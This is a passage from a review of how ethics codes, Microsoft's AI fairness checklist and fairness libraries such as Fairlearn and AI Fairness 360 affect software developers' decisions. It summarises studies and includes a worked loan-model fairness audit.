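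Many commenters also wanted clear definitions of "harm" and "public good". The task force declined, explaining in Communications of the ACM that this was partly because social values change and partly because it expects professionals to develop their own skill in ethical analysis. Some members objected to the whole direction of the update. In a letter to the same magazine, *Keep the ACM Code of Ethics As It Is* (2018), Simonelis complained that ACM was a computing society, not a society of activists, and promised to vote against the new Code if members got a vote. The decision belonged to the ACM Council, which adopted the Code in June 2018.

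This was a serious consultation, but members could neither choose the problems nor block the result, so it wasn't participatory design in the Scandinavian sense. On Ives and Olson's scale, it was involvement by advice. The discussion website was open to anyone interested, but the process gave no special role to people outside computing who are affected by software.

The task force's published accounts describe asking people what they thought of the drafts, not watching developers apply them to a decision, so the consultation was not a usability test either. The request for definitions is the kind of problem a usability test would reveal. The task force had a principled reason not to fix it, whereas a software company would normally change a menu that many users said they couldn't understand.

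### The experiment

For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen group (29 students and 49 professionals) that the ACM Code was the backbone of the company's culture, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. They told the control group (34 students and 56 professionals) only that the backbone was strong ethical standards. The students saw the second draft of the new Code because ACM had not finished it yet.

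Participants then read 11 vignettes, short descriptions of situations that call for a decision. For each, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. The researchers based the vignettes on an earlier study of business students, questions that developers had posted online, and two news stories. They tested 21 vignettes on nine graduate students and preferred those that divided opinion, reasoning that people don't need a code to answer easy questions.

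One of the vignettes resembles a dispute between Uber and Waymo, a self-driving car company, that began after a Waymo engineer took code home. In the vignette, a developer can't meet an approaching deadline in normal working hours, and the company does not allow staff to take the computer out of the office. The developer can download the data to a personal hard drive and work at home, or stay late at the office. The Code gives fairly clear guidance here, which is to protect confidential information and to follow the organisation's rules unless there is a compelling ethical reason not to.

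Among the professionals, 41 of the 49 who had seen the Code chose to stay late, as did 47 of the 56 in the control group, or 84 per cent of each. Among the students, 27 of the 29 who had seen the Code (93 per cent) and 32 of the 34 in the control group (94 per cent) chose to stay late.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, for students or professionals. They also tracked whether the students opened the full Code or spent at least half a minute on the background page. Only two students in the Code group did neither, and excluding them did not change the results.

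McNamara and colleagues did find one difference unrelated to the Code. Another vignette was based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official tests and reduced pollution only during them. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would write software to evade a test, compared with 12 of the other 44. They suggest that news stories might influence developers more than codes of ethics do. But the study did not randomly assign which students knew about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

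### How much the null result shows

The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. If half of the professionals in the control group would choose a particular action, the Code would have to raise that share to about 76 per cent for an experiment with groups of 49 and 56 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, even without correcting for testing 11 vignettes. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent would have required almost 400 people in each group. The experiment would probably have missed a change in the decisions of one developer in ten, which would be enough to make a code well worth having.

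The largest gap in the results was on a vignette about intellectual property, where 35 of the 49 professionals who saw the Code chose the first action (71 per cent), compared with 28 of the 56 in the control group (50 per cent). Tested alone with the researchers' method, this difference has a p-value of about 0.02, which would normally count as significant. But running 11 independent tests at the 5 per cent level gives a 43 per cent chance of at least one false positive. To allow for this, the researchers applied a correction, under which a single outlying result would need a p-value below about 0.0045. The correction was appropriate, but it made small effects even harder to find. A combined analysis of each person's 11 answers might have picked up a small shift across many vignettes.

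Near-unanimous agreement is a smaller problem. It left hardly any students to persuade on the hard-drive vignette, but opinion was divided on most of the others. On the vignette about evading a test, 42 of the 105 professionals said they would write the software, including 21 of the 49 who had seen the Code.

The control group also got a reminder about ethics, so the experiment compared the ACM Code with a vaguer appeal to strong ethical standards. If both made people a little more careful, the comparison would not show it. The answers were also hypothetical. Participants risked nothing by refusing an order in a questionnaire, so they may have sounded braver than they would be at work. But a questionnaire also can't reproduce the situations in which a code might help most, such as an argument with a manager.

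Above all, the study measured exposure to the Code, not adoption of it. The participants saw the Code because a researcher showed it to them, and they had no colleagues who used it and no employer who enforced it. The study also found incidentally that only 39 of the 105 professionals and 24 of the 63 students already knew that ACM had a code, and the rest could not have adopted it, however wide the consultation behind it.

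Later writers have sometimes read too much into the result. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites it to support the view that ethical guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. Murphy-Hill was more careful when he told his university, NC State (2018), that the researchers were "unable to find any effect". McNamara and colleagues cite several experiments outside software in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and others that found no effect. A brief look at the ACM Code probably does not have a large effect on what developers say they would do.

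### Whether a code can settle a design decision

Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, argue that codes fail because their values are underdetermined, which a larger sample would not change. Underdetermined values do not settle what to do in a particular case. Most codes include both privacy and transparency, for example. Developers can often improve a badly designed product on both counts, and they hardly need a code to tell them to do that. Eventually, more of one value means less of the other, and they have to choose a balance.

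The right balance between privacy and transparency depends on the product. Gogoll and colleagues compare two apps that track people's locations, one to enforce anti-doping rules for professional athletes and the other to help ordinary people find the shortest route to a holiday destination. Many people would accept constant tracking in the first case and be appalled by it in the second, but a list of values that includes both privacy and transparency supports either design. Developers can then pick whichever value is easiest to satisfy, or follow their gut feeling and cite the code afterwards.

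They propose instead that development teams deliberate about each product as they build it. The team identifies the values at stake, examines them using several ethical theories, and works out what they mean for particular features. The scope is limited because society and management have already decided a great deal by the time developers start work. A team building a care robot for elderly people usually can't decide whether such robots should exist, but it may be able to design the robot so that it never needs to store video of its patients.

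The argument is convincing about trade-offs, but it covers only some of the decisions developers face. The ACM Code is also a little more helpful than a bare list of values, since it gives more weight to the needs of less advantaged groups when interests conflict. Underdetermination doesn't explain the answers about evading a test either. The Code clearly prohibits deliberately misleading claims, yet 43 per cent of the professionals who had just seen it said they would write the software. They may have skimmed the Code or thought the decision was for management, and a more precise Code would fix neither problem.

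Gogoll and colleagues' case for deliberation is also conceptual, and they did not test whether teams that deliberate make better decisions than teams with a code. They reject putting an ethicist on every team as too expensive, so engineers would have to do most of the deliberating themselves. In a survey reported in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), about 30 per cent of respondents never worked with experts from fields such as ethics, law or sociology on AI projects. Engineers can deliberate carefully and still not know how a product will affect people unlike themselves.

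A defender of codes can reply that they do more than guide design decisions. Gogoll and colleagues themselves cite the philosopher Michael Davis, who argued in 1998 that a code also gives a profession a standard for judging its members' conduct and helps it understand what kind of profession it is. ACM also wants its Code to help professionals resist pressure to act unethically, and "my profession forbids this" is a stronger objection to give a manager than "I don't like this". Engineers at Volkswagen did object to management about the emissions software, but did not take their concerns to the authorities.

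The vignette experiment did not test this use of a code, because its participants had no manager to resist. ACM's procedure prohibits retaliation against people who report violations of the Code in good faith, but ACM can punish only its members and has no power over employers. A developer who cites the Code has a good argument but may still lose their job, whereas the repair workers at Örebro had a union that could delay a planning system.

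### What practitioners said stood in the way

In *Operationalising AI ethics*, Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021) asked AI practitioners why ethical principles had so little influence on their work. They collected 54 survey responses and interviewed six people in the UK. With so few participants, their percentages are only a rough guide, and they date from before many companies had set up responsible-AI programmes. Of the survey respondents, 91 per cent considered it very important to design AI products ethically, so indifference is an unlikely explanation, at least among people willing to answer such a survey.

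Vague principles were part of the problem. One interviewee wanted to do the right thing but said "we just don't know what that is or how to do it". About a fifth of respondents had a code of conduct available, and 24 per cent said they would find one useful. The gap was wider for ethical design specifications, which 13 per cent had used and 28 per cent would find useful. This supports the usual argument for replacing abstract codes with something more practical, such as a checklist.

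The other barriers had little to do with the wording of the principles. Practitioners found it hard to justify the extra time and money without a clear return. They disagreed about who was responsible, and only 13 per cent thought executives should be. Fewer than two thirds felt confident that they knew whom to approach with a concern, that anyone would listen, or that they had enough time to think about ethical implications. Interviewees also feared retaliation. Several mentioned Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper.

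Morley and colleagues recommended building ethics into existing work, because one interviewee saw ethics as "something else to do". For example, project management software could prompt teams with a specific question at a given stage, and an ethics review could become as routine as a code review. This recommendation is in line with the workflow-fit prediction, and it may well help with the shortage of time. But several interviewees asked for enforceable standards, which are closer to a mandate than to a better-designed code.

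## Microsoft's AI fairness checklist, designed with practitioners

Many people who find ethical principles too vague would like a checklist instead. Madaio, Stark and colleagues wrote one for AI fairness with the help of 48 practitioners, and described the work in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). The checklist is the clearest case of co-design applied to an ethics tool, because its intended users commented on the draft item by item. There is much less evidence about whether anyone used it.

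The idea for the checklist came from Hanna Wallach, who led Microsoft's internal working group on fairness. According to Microsoft Research's *Fairness and interpretability in AI*, people kept asking her for software that would find unfairness automatically. She didn't think one tool could do that for every system. After hearing a podcast about checklists, she decided that people really wanted a framework for thinking about the problem.

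Pilots and surgeons mostly use checklists to remember steps they already know. Madaio and colleagues preferred the example of structural engineering, where a checklist makes sure that the right people have discussed the risks, including risks that nobody could list in advance. In an interview for Radical AI's *Checklists and Principles and Values, Oh My!*, Madaio said that if the soil differs from what the engineers expected, the people who surveyed it need to talk to the people designing the foundations.

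In aviation, manufacturers often wrote the checklists and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures, so pilots skipped or merged items that seemed redundant. Misuse of checklists contributed to several airline crashes in the 1980s. Madaio and colleagues also cite a 2012 review of surgical checklists, which found that hospitals used them more, and to better effect, when the people concerned helped to design and introduce them. This gives some support to the prediction about participation, but someone who downloads a published checklist has had no part in designing or introducing it.

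### Drafting and revising the checklist

The 48 participants came from 12 technology companies and worked on 37 products, services and consulting projects. Fifteen were product or programme managers and 13 were data scientists or machine learning engineers. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so the participants were probably more interested in fairness than most of their colleagues.

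The researchers began in 2019 with 14 interviews about how teams dealt with fairness and what they would want from a checklist. They showed the interviewees a surgical checklist, but not one for AI. Meanwhile, Wallach and others at Microsoft wrote a first draft from existing checklists and research.

In the first round of workshops, 19 people saw the draft on a wall, in six columns for six stages of development. They suggested changes on sticky notes and put coloured dots on items that would be especially easy or difficult for their teams. The researchers then revised the draft and drew storyboards (short sequences of pictures) of a checklist succeeding or failing in a company. The second round had 21 people in 19 sessions, so nearly everyone attended alone. They commented on the new draft and the storyboards, and the researchers revised the checklist again.

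Each workshop lasted 90 minutes, and nearly all the participants attended only one session. They gave advice but had far less influence than the Norwegian union branches did.

The paper describes the revisions only in general terms. One clear addition was a set of "pause points", moments such as a design review when a team already stops and could work through part of the checklist. The researchers say they arranged the checklist by stage of development because participants felt strongly that a checklist should fit their existing workflow. But the first draft already had the six stages, so the workshops probably confirmed that decision rather than prompting it.

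Most participants thought it would be hard to consult a wide range of people about a system, because they lacked the resources or did not know how. Several expected trouble with monitoring fairness after launch. The researchers kept both in the final checklist, partly to help teams push for change in their organisations. Cutting these items would have made the checklist easier to use, but they are among the ones most likely to protect people outside the company.

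All 48 workshop participants were practitioners, and none was there to represent the people affected by the technology. The hosts of the Radical AI podcast nonetheless described the workshops as sessions with people "actually impacted and harmed by the technology". Affected people have a say only if a team later follows the checklist items about consulting them.

### What the checklist contains

The published version, Madaio et al.'s *AI Fairness Checklist*, covers a system from the first idea to its maintenance after launch.

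| Stage | Some suggested moments | Example of an item |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | Meetings to approve a new product | Consider who would gain power because of the system and who would lose it |
| Define | Specification and design reviews | Define fairness criteria and how far the system may deviate from them |
| Prototype | Go/no-go discussions, code reviews | "Undertake user testing with diverse stakeholders" |
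| Build | Reviews before the product ships | Assess the production system against the fairness criteria |
| Launch | Final review before launch | "Establish processes for deciding when to roll back or shut down" |
| Evolve | Regular product reviews | "Revise system at regular intervals to capture changes in societal norms and expectations" |

Suppose a bank is building a loan model. At the Envision stage, the team would list the people the model might affect, including applicants, and consider whether the model should exist. At the Define stage, the team might decide that approval rates for creditworthy men and women should differ by no more than two percentage points. It would then test a prototype against that limit. If the prototype failed and the team couldn't fix it, the team would write down why and consider abandoning the project. The option of abandoning development or deployment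 appears 13 times in the checklist.

The team set the two-point limit itself, because the checklist contains no thresholds and does not define fairness. Wallach and her colleagues left both out so that teams would have to discuss what fairness meant for their system. This makes the checklist closer to the team deliberation that Gogoll and colleagues recommend than to a code of ethics. It also means two teams could complete every item and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

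### What participants wanted and feared

Most participants' companies had no formal process for fairness. Teams looked for a fix when someone noticed a problem or two engineers happened to discuss one. This left the work to a few committed people who had to keep interrupting everyone else. One participant described being "the annoying squeaky wheel". Others wanted to push harder for fairness but feared for their careers, and one pointed out that it is easy for senior staff to tell junior designers not to worry about that.

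Participants hoped that a checklist would make concerns easier to raise, because raising one is less of a personal challenge to colleagues when the item is already on the agenda. One participant had seen this with accessibility, the work of making products usable by disabled people. Once there was a checklist, a single person could ask for a review, and teams eventually began to delay launches over accessibility problems. Madaio and colleagues also cite research that found nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after hospitals introduced surgical checklists.

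A checklist could also protect time for fairness work. One product manager said that even when everyone in the room cared, anything outside the official process was dropped first when time ran short. Other practitioners wanted support from senior management, worked examples, and freedom to adapt the items. One suggested that a vice-president could review each product manager's red, yellow and green fairness ratings every quarter.

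Participants mainly feared that people would tick boxes without thinking about the problem behind the list. They had seen this with security checklists, when teams assumed that a completed list meant a secure product. A data scientist worried that highly procedural processes produce "really procedural understandings of fairness". Participants also expected teams to game any numerical target, particularly where a company rewards managers for appearing to do the right thing.

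The vice-president's ratings would make this worse. Participants wanted fairness to become official and measurable so that it could compete with other priorities, but people learn to game official measures. The researchers responded with open-ended wording such as "scrutinize", which gives teams no easy target. Teams can still treat the checklist as box-ticking by discussing an item for two minutes and moving on. The wording may even make superficial work harder to spot, because a reviewer can check whether a model meets a two-point limit but needs time and expertise to judge whether a team has scrutinised it properly.

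The study recorded what practitioners said about their current work, what they thought of the draft, and how they imagined using a checklist. It did not measure adoption, follow a team as it used the checklist on a real project, or compare the checklist with one written by researchers alone. Madaio and colleagues planned pilot studies with teams. When the Radical AI hosts asked how to get development teams to use the checklist, Madaio called it a crucial open question.

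### The work of adapting the checklist

Four years later, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied what teams have to do before they can use the checklist, in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*. They interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations, mostly large technology companies, for about an hour each. Participants described a recent project, then adapted the checklist to their own work while thinking aloud. They also drew storyboards of how their teams had adapted, or would adapt, such a checklist. Three had already used this checklist and one had used Deon, an ethics checklist for data scientists. The others had to imagine much of the process.

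Participants wanted to add rules from their own fields and drop items that did not apply. The Deon user, who worked in healthcare, described adding concerns about protected patient information. The checklist was arranged by stage, which was meant to fit everyone's workflow, but some participants wanted to change this structure. One asked whether a team could skip stages that weren't relevant, and another would have grouped the items by theme, with fairness testing in one place and affected groups in another.

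Teams would also have to turn the checklist's items into specific tasks, find people to do them, set deadlines, and decide which tasks could wait. One participant, who worked on policy and risk, loved the question about who gains and loses power but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" The same participant wanted to attach the checklist to the existing privacy review, since people were already tired of reviews. That would save time, but the researchers warn that teams could overlook fairness among the privacy questions. Others wanted the checklist inside their project management software, though some companies' proprietary software makes this difficult.

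Researchers who study workplaces call this "articulation work", meaning the planning, persuading and coordinating that allows other work to happen. Madaio and colleagues found that employers tended to undervalue it. Participants mostly expected product managers to do it with advice from data scientists, and a few would have involved outsiders such as nurses. But many practitioners don't know enough about how a system might treat different groups of people.

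Participants also did not know who should judge whether a team had completed an item properly, or who could stop a project that failed a fairness test. One wanted a specialist adviser to approve the work. Another feared that compliance officers would turn the checklist into "busywork" and preferred to use it to start conversations with the people in charge. The checklist includes 13 reminders to consider abandoning a system, but these are of little use to a data scientist who isn't allowed to make that decision.

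Participants did see benefits in the extra work, since going through the items together could teach people about fairness and give them a common vocabulary. The Deon user's team discussed early on whether a model should include race or gender, and could refer back to that conversation when the question came up again. The team needed information about race and gender to measure whether the model affected groups differently. If such discussion is the main benefit of a checklist, a checklist that needed no adaptation might do less good.

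### Why each team had to redesign it

Teams still have to adapt the checklist, even though 48 practitioners were consulted, because those practitioners' systems and companies were so different. A loan model can deny people money, while a translation system may work badly for speakers of some languages. A large company may have formal reviews at every stage, while participants from start-ups said they had no formal process for any part of software development. Wording that covers all these cases has to be general, so each team must work out how it applies to its own system. Spotify's researchers avoided much of this problem by writing a checklist for bias in the company's own music recommendations, but that checklist is of limited use to a company such as a bank.

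The researchers expected this. Participants in the first study had already said that product managers would need to tailor the checklist, and the published version describes its items as a starting point for teams to customise. The second study added an account of how much work the tailoring takes and how few people have the time, knowledge and authority to do it.

Adapting the checklist has probably become more work because many teams now start with a large model that another company has trained. They can't define its training data, as the checklist's second stage requires, and may not know what the data were. Madaio and colleagues noted that such teams would have to decide which items still applied and which were another team's responsibility.

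Customisation also gives teams a way to avoid difficult questions. A manager can remove the item about whether the system should exist as easily as one about a law that doesn't apply. Madaio and colleagues ask how far people can adapt a tool before it stops reflecting its designers' values, but do not propose a limit.

### Use of the checklist since 2020

There appear to be no published figures on how many teams use the checklist, inside or outside Microsoft. The best direct evidence is that three of the 13 people in the 2024 study had already used it, but the researchers recruited partly through their own networks, so this proportion doesn't show how common its use is. Microsoft Research's *AI Fairness Checklist* (2021), the project's web page, lists support for adoption among its aims but gives no usage figures.

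Microsoft also seems to promote the checklist less than it once did. *info responsible ai at microsoft* (2023), a personal blog post, listed it among the company's public resources. Microsoft's *Tools and practices* page lists Fairlearn and an impact assessment template but not the checklist.

However, in a reference guide to the 2022 version of its Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft reports that many elements of the checklist "became requirements" of the standard. Teams that build AI systems at the company must meet these requirements, so a team could be doing what the checklist recommends without ever having seen it.

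The Standard (Microsoft, 2022), published in June 2022, also deals with the problem of authority. Teams must complete an impact assessment early in a system's development and get approval from named reviewers before development starts. Where the fairness goals apply, teams must identify groups at risk, choose measures, and set a target for the largest acceptable difference between groups. Each team still sets its own targets, and these are open to the gaming that participants feared.

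The reference guide does not list which elements came from the checklist. Practitioners in the 2020 study had expected difficulty with both consulting a wide range of people and monitoring fairness after launch. The 2022 Standard required continued fairness evaluation but only recommended working with members of the affected groups. If a difference between groups remained, its fairness goals required teams to document any justifiable reasons and tell customers about the difference, whereas the checklist would have them consider abandoning the system. Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report*, reports that the company has since reworked the Standard, so these may not be the current rules.

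This history gives the participation prediction little support. Practitioners helped design the checklist, but there is little evidence that anyone used it voluntarily, and its content spread because Microsoft mandated it. Practitioners' advice may have made the items realistic enough for Microsoft to require, but the reference guide also credits many sources that were not co-designed, so influence clearly did not require co-design. The case is not strong evidence against participation either, because nobody has measured adoption or tested a similar checklist written without practitioners' help.

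The evidence on workflow fit is more informative. Practitioners in both studies wanted the checklist to fit their existing work, but the designers could not tailor it to everyone, so each team had to adapt it. Researchers who rate a tool's workflow fit without asking who will adapt it may therefore overestimate how easily teams can adopt it. Microsoft's decision to require continued fairness evaluation also suggests that a company can impose a practice that fits badly if it considers the practice important enough. Microsoft's published requirements cannot show whether its teams then do the work carefully or only as a formality.

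## Fairness software: AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn

Microsoft's checklist includes testing a system against fairness criteria, and open-source fairness libraries provide ready-made code for the calculations. The two that researchers have studied most are AI Fairness 360, which IBM released in 2018, and Fairlearn, which an open-source community now maintains. A data scientist who already measures a model's accuracy in Python can add a fairness measure in a few lines of code, so these libraries require less change to existing work than most ethics tools do.

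### An audit of a loan model

To compare groups, the data scientist tells the library what the model predicted for each person in the test data, what happened, and which group the person belongs to. Suppose the bank from the checklist example tests its loan model on 1,000 past borrowers, 600 men and 400 women, and 70 per cent of each group repaid their loans. The model is right about 804 borrowers, an accuracy of about 80 per cent, and a problem appears only when the data scientist splits the results by sex.

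| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, and the model approves them | 378 | 210 |
| Repaid, but the model refuses them | 42 | 70 |
| Defaulted, but the model approves them | 54 | 30 |
| Defaulted, and the model refuses them | 126 | 90 |

One common measure, demographic parity, compares approval rates. The model approves 72 per cent of the men and 60 per cent of the women, a gap of 12 percentage points. Equal opportunity compares approval rates among people who repaid, which are 90 per cent for the men and 75 per cent for the women, a gap of 15 points. Predictive parity compares the share of approved people who repaid, which is 87.5 per cent for both sexes.

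Each measure is reasonable for some purpose. A lender may want approval to mean the same thing for every customer, while a woman who would have repaid cares about her chance of getting the loan. A better model could satisfy all three measures in this example. But the measures generally conflict when groups repay at different rates, and the team has to choose. The bank's team had limited the gap between creditworthy men and women to two percentage points, so the model fails by a wide margin. A team that had set no limit in advance could report only predictive parity, and the model would score perfectly even though it refuses creditworthy women two and a half times as often as creditworthy men.

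Both libraries also contain methods for reducing a gap. They change the training data, the training process or the model's outputs. Reweighing, a method in AI Fairness 360, makes some training examples count for more than others until group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data. The weight for each combination is the number of examples one would expect if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. If the bank's training data have the same size and proportions as its test data, the weight for women who repaid is

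(0.4 × 0.7 × 1,000) / 280 = 1,

and the other three weights are also 1. Reweighing would therefore change nothing, because the women in the data already repay as often as the men. The cause must lie elsewhere. For example, the bank's records may predict repayment less well for women. A data scientist who did not know this could run the method, get the same model back, and truthfully report that she had applied a mitigation technique.

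Fairlearn can instead train the model under a constraint, such as a limit on the equal-opportunity gap. The bank could also keep the model unchanged and lower the score that women need for approval. Suppose the lower cut-off adds 42 women who repaid and 24 who defaulted. The bank now approves 90 per cent of creditworthy women, the same as for men, but the share of approved women who repay falls to 82 per cent. The bank may also have a legal problem. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues point out in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023) that giving each group its own threshold is a form of direct discrimination.

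The audit also leaves out everyone the bank turned down, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid. If the bank refused creditworthy women, no calculation on these 1,000 borrowers would show it.

### Early studies of users

The calculations are simple, but early studies found that practitioners had trouble with nearly every other part of using the toolkits. Thirunahari, in *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, summarises a 2021 study by Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh, who ran a focus group, compared six toolkits, interviewed practitioners and then surveyed a larger number. The toolkits were hard to learn and gave little guidance on choosing a measure. They either showed too much information or oversimplified complex results, and colleagues without technical training needed someone to explain the results to them. Practitioners also had trouble connecting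 the toolkits to their existing models, so using one in a real product can take much more work than the few lines of code in a tutorial suggest. Lee and Singh warned that a badly designed toolkit could "engender false confidence in flawed algorithms".

People seem to act on what a toolkit shows them even when it is confusing, which makes that warning more important. For *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021), Richardson and colleagues gave 20 machine learning practitioners a simulated scenario in which they used fairness toolkits to make critical decisions. The toolkits strongly influenced the decisions, although the researchers thought they presented their results poorly.

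*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) reports on eleven practitioners who thought aloud while using Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 on a task about tutoring for students, and on a later survey to see how far the findings applied to others. Some participants copied example code from the documentation. Most programmers learn a new library this way, but an example about lending contains somebody else's decisions about which groups and errors matter, and the code will run on student data without any warning.

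Participants also changed the problem to suit the toolkit. For example, a school that can afford to tutor only 50 students needs to rank its students by how much they need help. If the library's examples all concern yes-or-no predictions, an engineer may be tempted to predict whether each student will fail and audit those predictions instead. The school then has a fairness result for the predictions but not for the ranking it needed.

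Other participants removed sensitive attributes such as race or sex from the model's inputs, an approach researchers call fairness through unawareness. The bank's model might still use occupation or working hours as a proxy for an applicant's sex. And a data scientist who deletes the sex column altogether can no longer calculate any of the measures in the audit.

Both libraries have changed since these studies, so some complaints about particular features are probably out of date. Better documentation could prevent some of the copying, but it is less likely to help users who don't realise they have chosen the wrong measure.

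### Running every measure

In 2022, Balayn and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners, 20 of whom had already worked with Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. Each practitioner received a realistic brief from a fictional hospital that wanted to predict which patients would soon be readmitted, and described how they would build the model. The other ten, who were new to algorithmic fairness, then had a tutorial on one of the libraries and did a second task, predicting how much people would use medical services.

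The libraries helped the newcomers somewhat. On the first task, they did not naturally think about algorithmic fairness. After the tutorial, they discussed whether their models might be unfair, what they could do about it, and how fairness measures traded off against each other and against accuracy. More experienced participants used the libraries to save time and to explain fairness to people in the business who could not read code.

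But 12 of the 30 participants also took the libraries at face value. They ran every available measure without considering what it meant or whether it suited the task, and declared a model satisfactory once certain measures, often chosen arbitrarily, reached certain values. They included six of the 10 people who were new to fairness, four of the nine with some experience and two of the 11 with a lot, though with groups this small the differences could be due to chance. The overall proportion is probably at least as high among ordinary users, because the participants were unpaid volunteers, some of whom came from the libraries' own discussion channels.

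One participant said that for many companies fairness was "just a small checkbox". Practitioners had the same fear about Microsoft's checklist, but a library adds a risk because its output looks like a measurement. A table of fairness scores to three decimal places looks like careful work even when little thought went into it, so a reviewer may be less likely to question it than a checklist completed in two minutes.

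Participants' ideas about harm did not differ noticeably between the two libraries, which suggests that the libraries' design details mattered less than who was using them. All ten participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or interdisciplinary teams chose measures to suit the case. Of those who had learned mainly from code, half ran every measure without reflection. People who seek out such discussions may have been more thoughtful to begin with. However, some of the newcomers said that the interviewer's questions had changed their thinking more than the library had.

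It is hard to say whether the libraries are usable because that depends on the user's goal. A data scientist who wants a fairness score can get one quickly and without errors, and might rate the library 85 on the System Usability Scale. If the goal is to find out whether a bank treats women fairly, the same session may fail without lowering that rating.

Later interviews suggest that understanding is still a problem, and that time is another. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners who worked on AI projects in 23 countries. Some at first confused fairness with accuracy. The practitioners reported unclear definitions of fairness and limited support for measuring it. Their teams often put fairness behind model performance, missing features and deadlines, which a library can't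 extend even if it saves some programming time.

### A warning at the moment of choice

Most of these users had used a fairness library because they were already thinking about fairness or because a researcher had asked them to. Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026), in *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, tested showing a little fairness information to people who had not asked for it. They built a simple website where non-experts could make a loan model by ticking boxes, and ran a randomised experiment on it.

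They recruited 48 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and excluded 14 who failed attention checks or did not follow the instructions, leaving two groups of 17. Participants had ten minutes to build the best-performing model they could from 10,000 American mortgage records. They picked one of three standard algorithms and chose which facts about applicants the model would use, with race, gender and ethnicity among the options. The control group saw only the model's performance and some example predictions. The other group also saw a notice whenever they ticked a sensitive attribute, saying that it "can potentially introduce bias into the model", but they could ignore it. After training the model, this group also saw a chart of how often it approved qualified applicants in each demographic group.

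On average, the control group used 2.35 of the three sensitive attributes in their final models, and the group with the notice and chart used 1.12. The largest equal-opportunity gap across race, gender and ethnicity averaged 14.2 percentage points in the control group and 4.7 in the other group. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.0018 for the attributes and 0.0029 for the gap). The effect size for the gap (Cliff's delta) was −0.60, which means that a randomly chosen model from the group with the notice and chart would have a smaller gap than one from the control group about 80 per cent of the time.

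Usability scores, however, were slightly lower in the group with the notice and chart, which gave the website an average of 68.0 on the System Usability Scale, compared with 72.1 in the control group. The difference was not significant (p = 0.27), and Li and Toxtli-Hernández conclude that the additions did not harm usability. The experiment was too small to establish that. The standardised difference (Cohen's d) was 0.38, which is not negligible, and the 95 per cent confidence interval implied by their figures runs from about 12 points worse with the additions to about 3 points better. A loss of 12 points would take a product from slightly above average to well below it.

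Even so, the experiment shows why usability and effect on practice need to be measured separately. A company that chose between the two versions by usability score would have picked the one that produced gaps three times as large. Participants' moral judgement would not have corrected the mistake. Those who had the notice and chart rated their models slightly less acceptable for real lending decisions (3.05 against 3.60 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.09), perhaps because they had seen the remaining gaps. Unlike the interviews, the study assigned participants at random, so it also provides evidence of what people would have built without the extra information.

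The effect may not carry over to professional work. Participants had ten minutes, no colleagues and no customers, and they could tell fairly easily from the notice what the researchers cared about. An engineer who sees the same warning every day may stop reading it, as developers do with warnings from static analysis tools that raise too many false alarms. The study also didn't measure adoption, since participants couldn't turn the notice off, whereas a company could. Li and Toxtli-Hernández report no comparison of the models' accuracy, which a bank would probably ask about first.

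The notice also discourages people from using sensitive attributes, the same remedy practitioners chose in 2022, and this may become a bad habit. Leaving those attributes out seems to have worked on these mortgage records, but in other data the remaining information could reveal race almost as well. The chart is a better guide because it shows the gap itself. Everyone in the intervention group received both the notice and the chart, so the experiment can't show which made the difference.

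### Use in open-source projects

Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, searched GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, for projects that used any of 13 fairness libraries, including Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Of 1,885 candidate projects, 204 actually used one. Of these, 144 (about 71 per cent) were for learning and exploration, and the other 60 addressed real problems, some of them in law, business and healthcare.

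In the same year, Cannavale, Voria and colleagues applied a stricter filter in *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, narrowing 1,096 candidate projects to 20 real machine learning applications. For comparison, they cite a 2024 report in which GitHub counted nearly 150,000 public AI projects on its site, though most of these probably make no decisions about people and don't need a fairness audit.

Cannavale and colleagues also traced how the 20 projects changed over time. Developers mostly used the libraries to measure fairness, and they added the measures early and rarely edited that code again. Methods for reducing unfairness were rare, arrived later and did not last long. The researchers call this pattern "set-and-forget", but teams may not have forgotten the measures. Unedited code might still run every time a team retrains its model, and somebody might read the results. The short life of the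 mitigation code is harder to justify, although some teams may have solved the problem by collecting better data.

Users' questions suggest the same difficulties as the interviews. Das and colleagues analysed 4,212 issue reports and comments on the 13 libraries' GitHub pages. People reported bugs and installation problems, but they also asked what fairness meant in their situation, which method to use, and how to tell whether a mitigation had worked. Maintainers can fix an installation problem for everyone at once, but the right fairness measure depends on where it is used, such as in a particular hospital.

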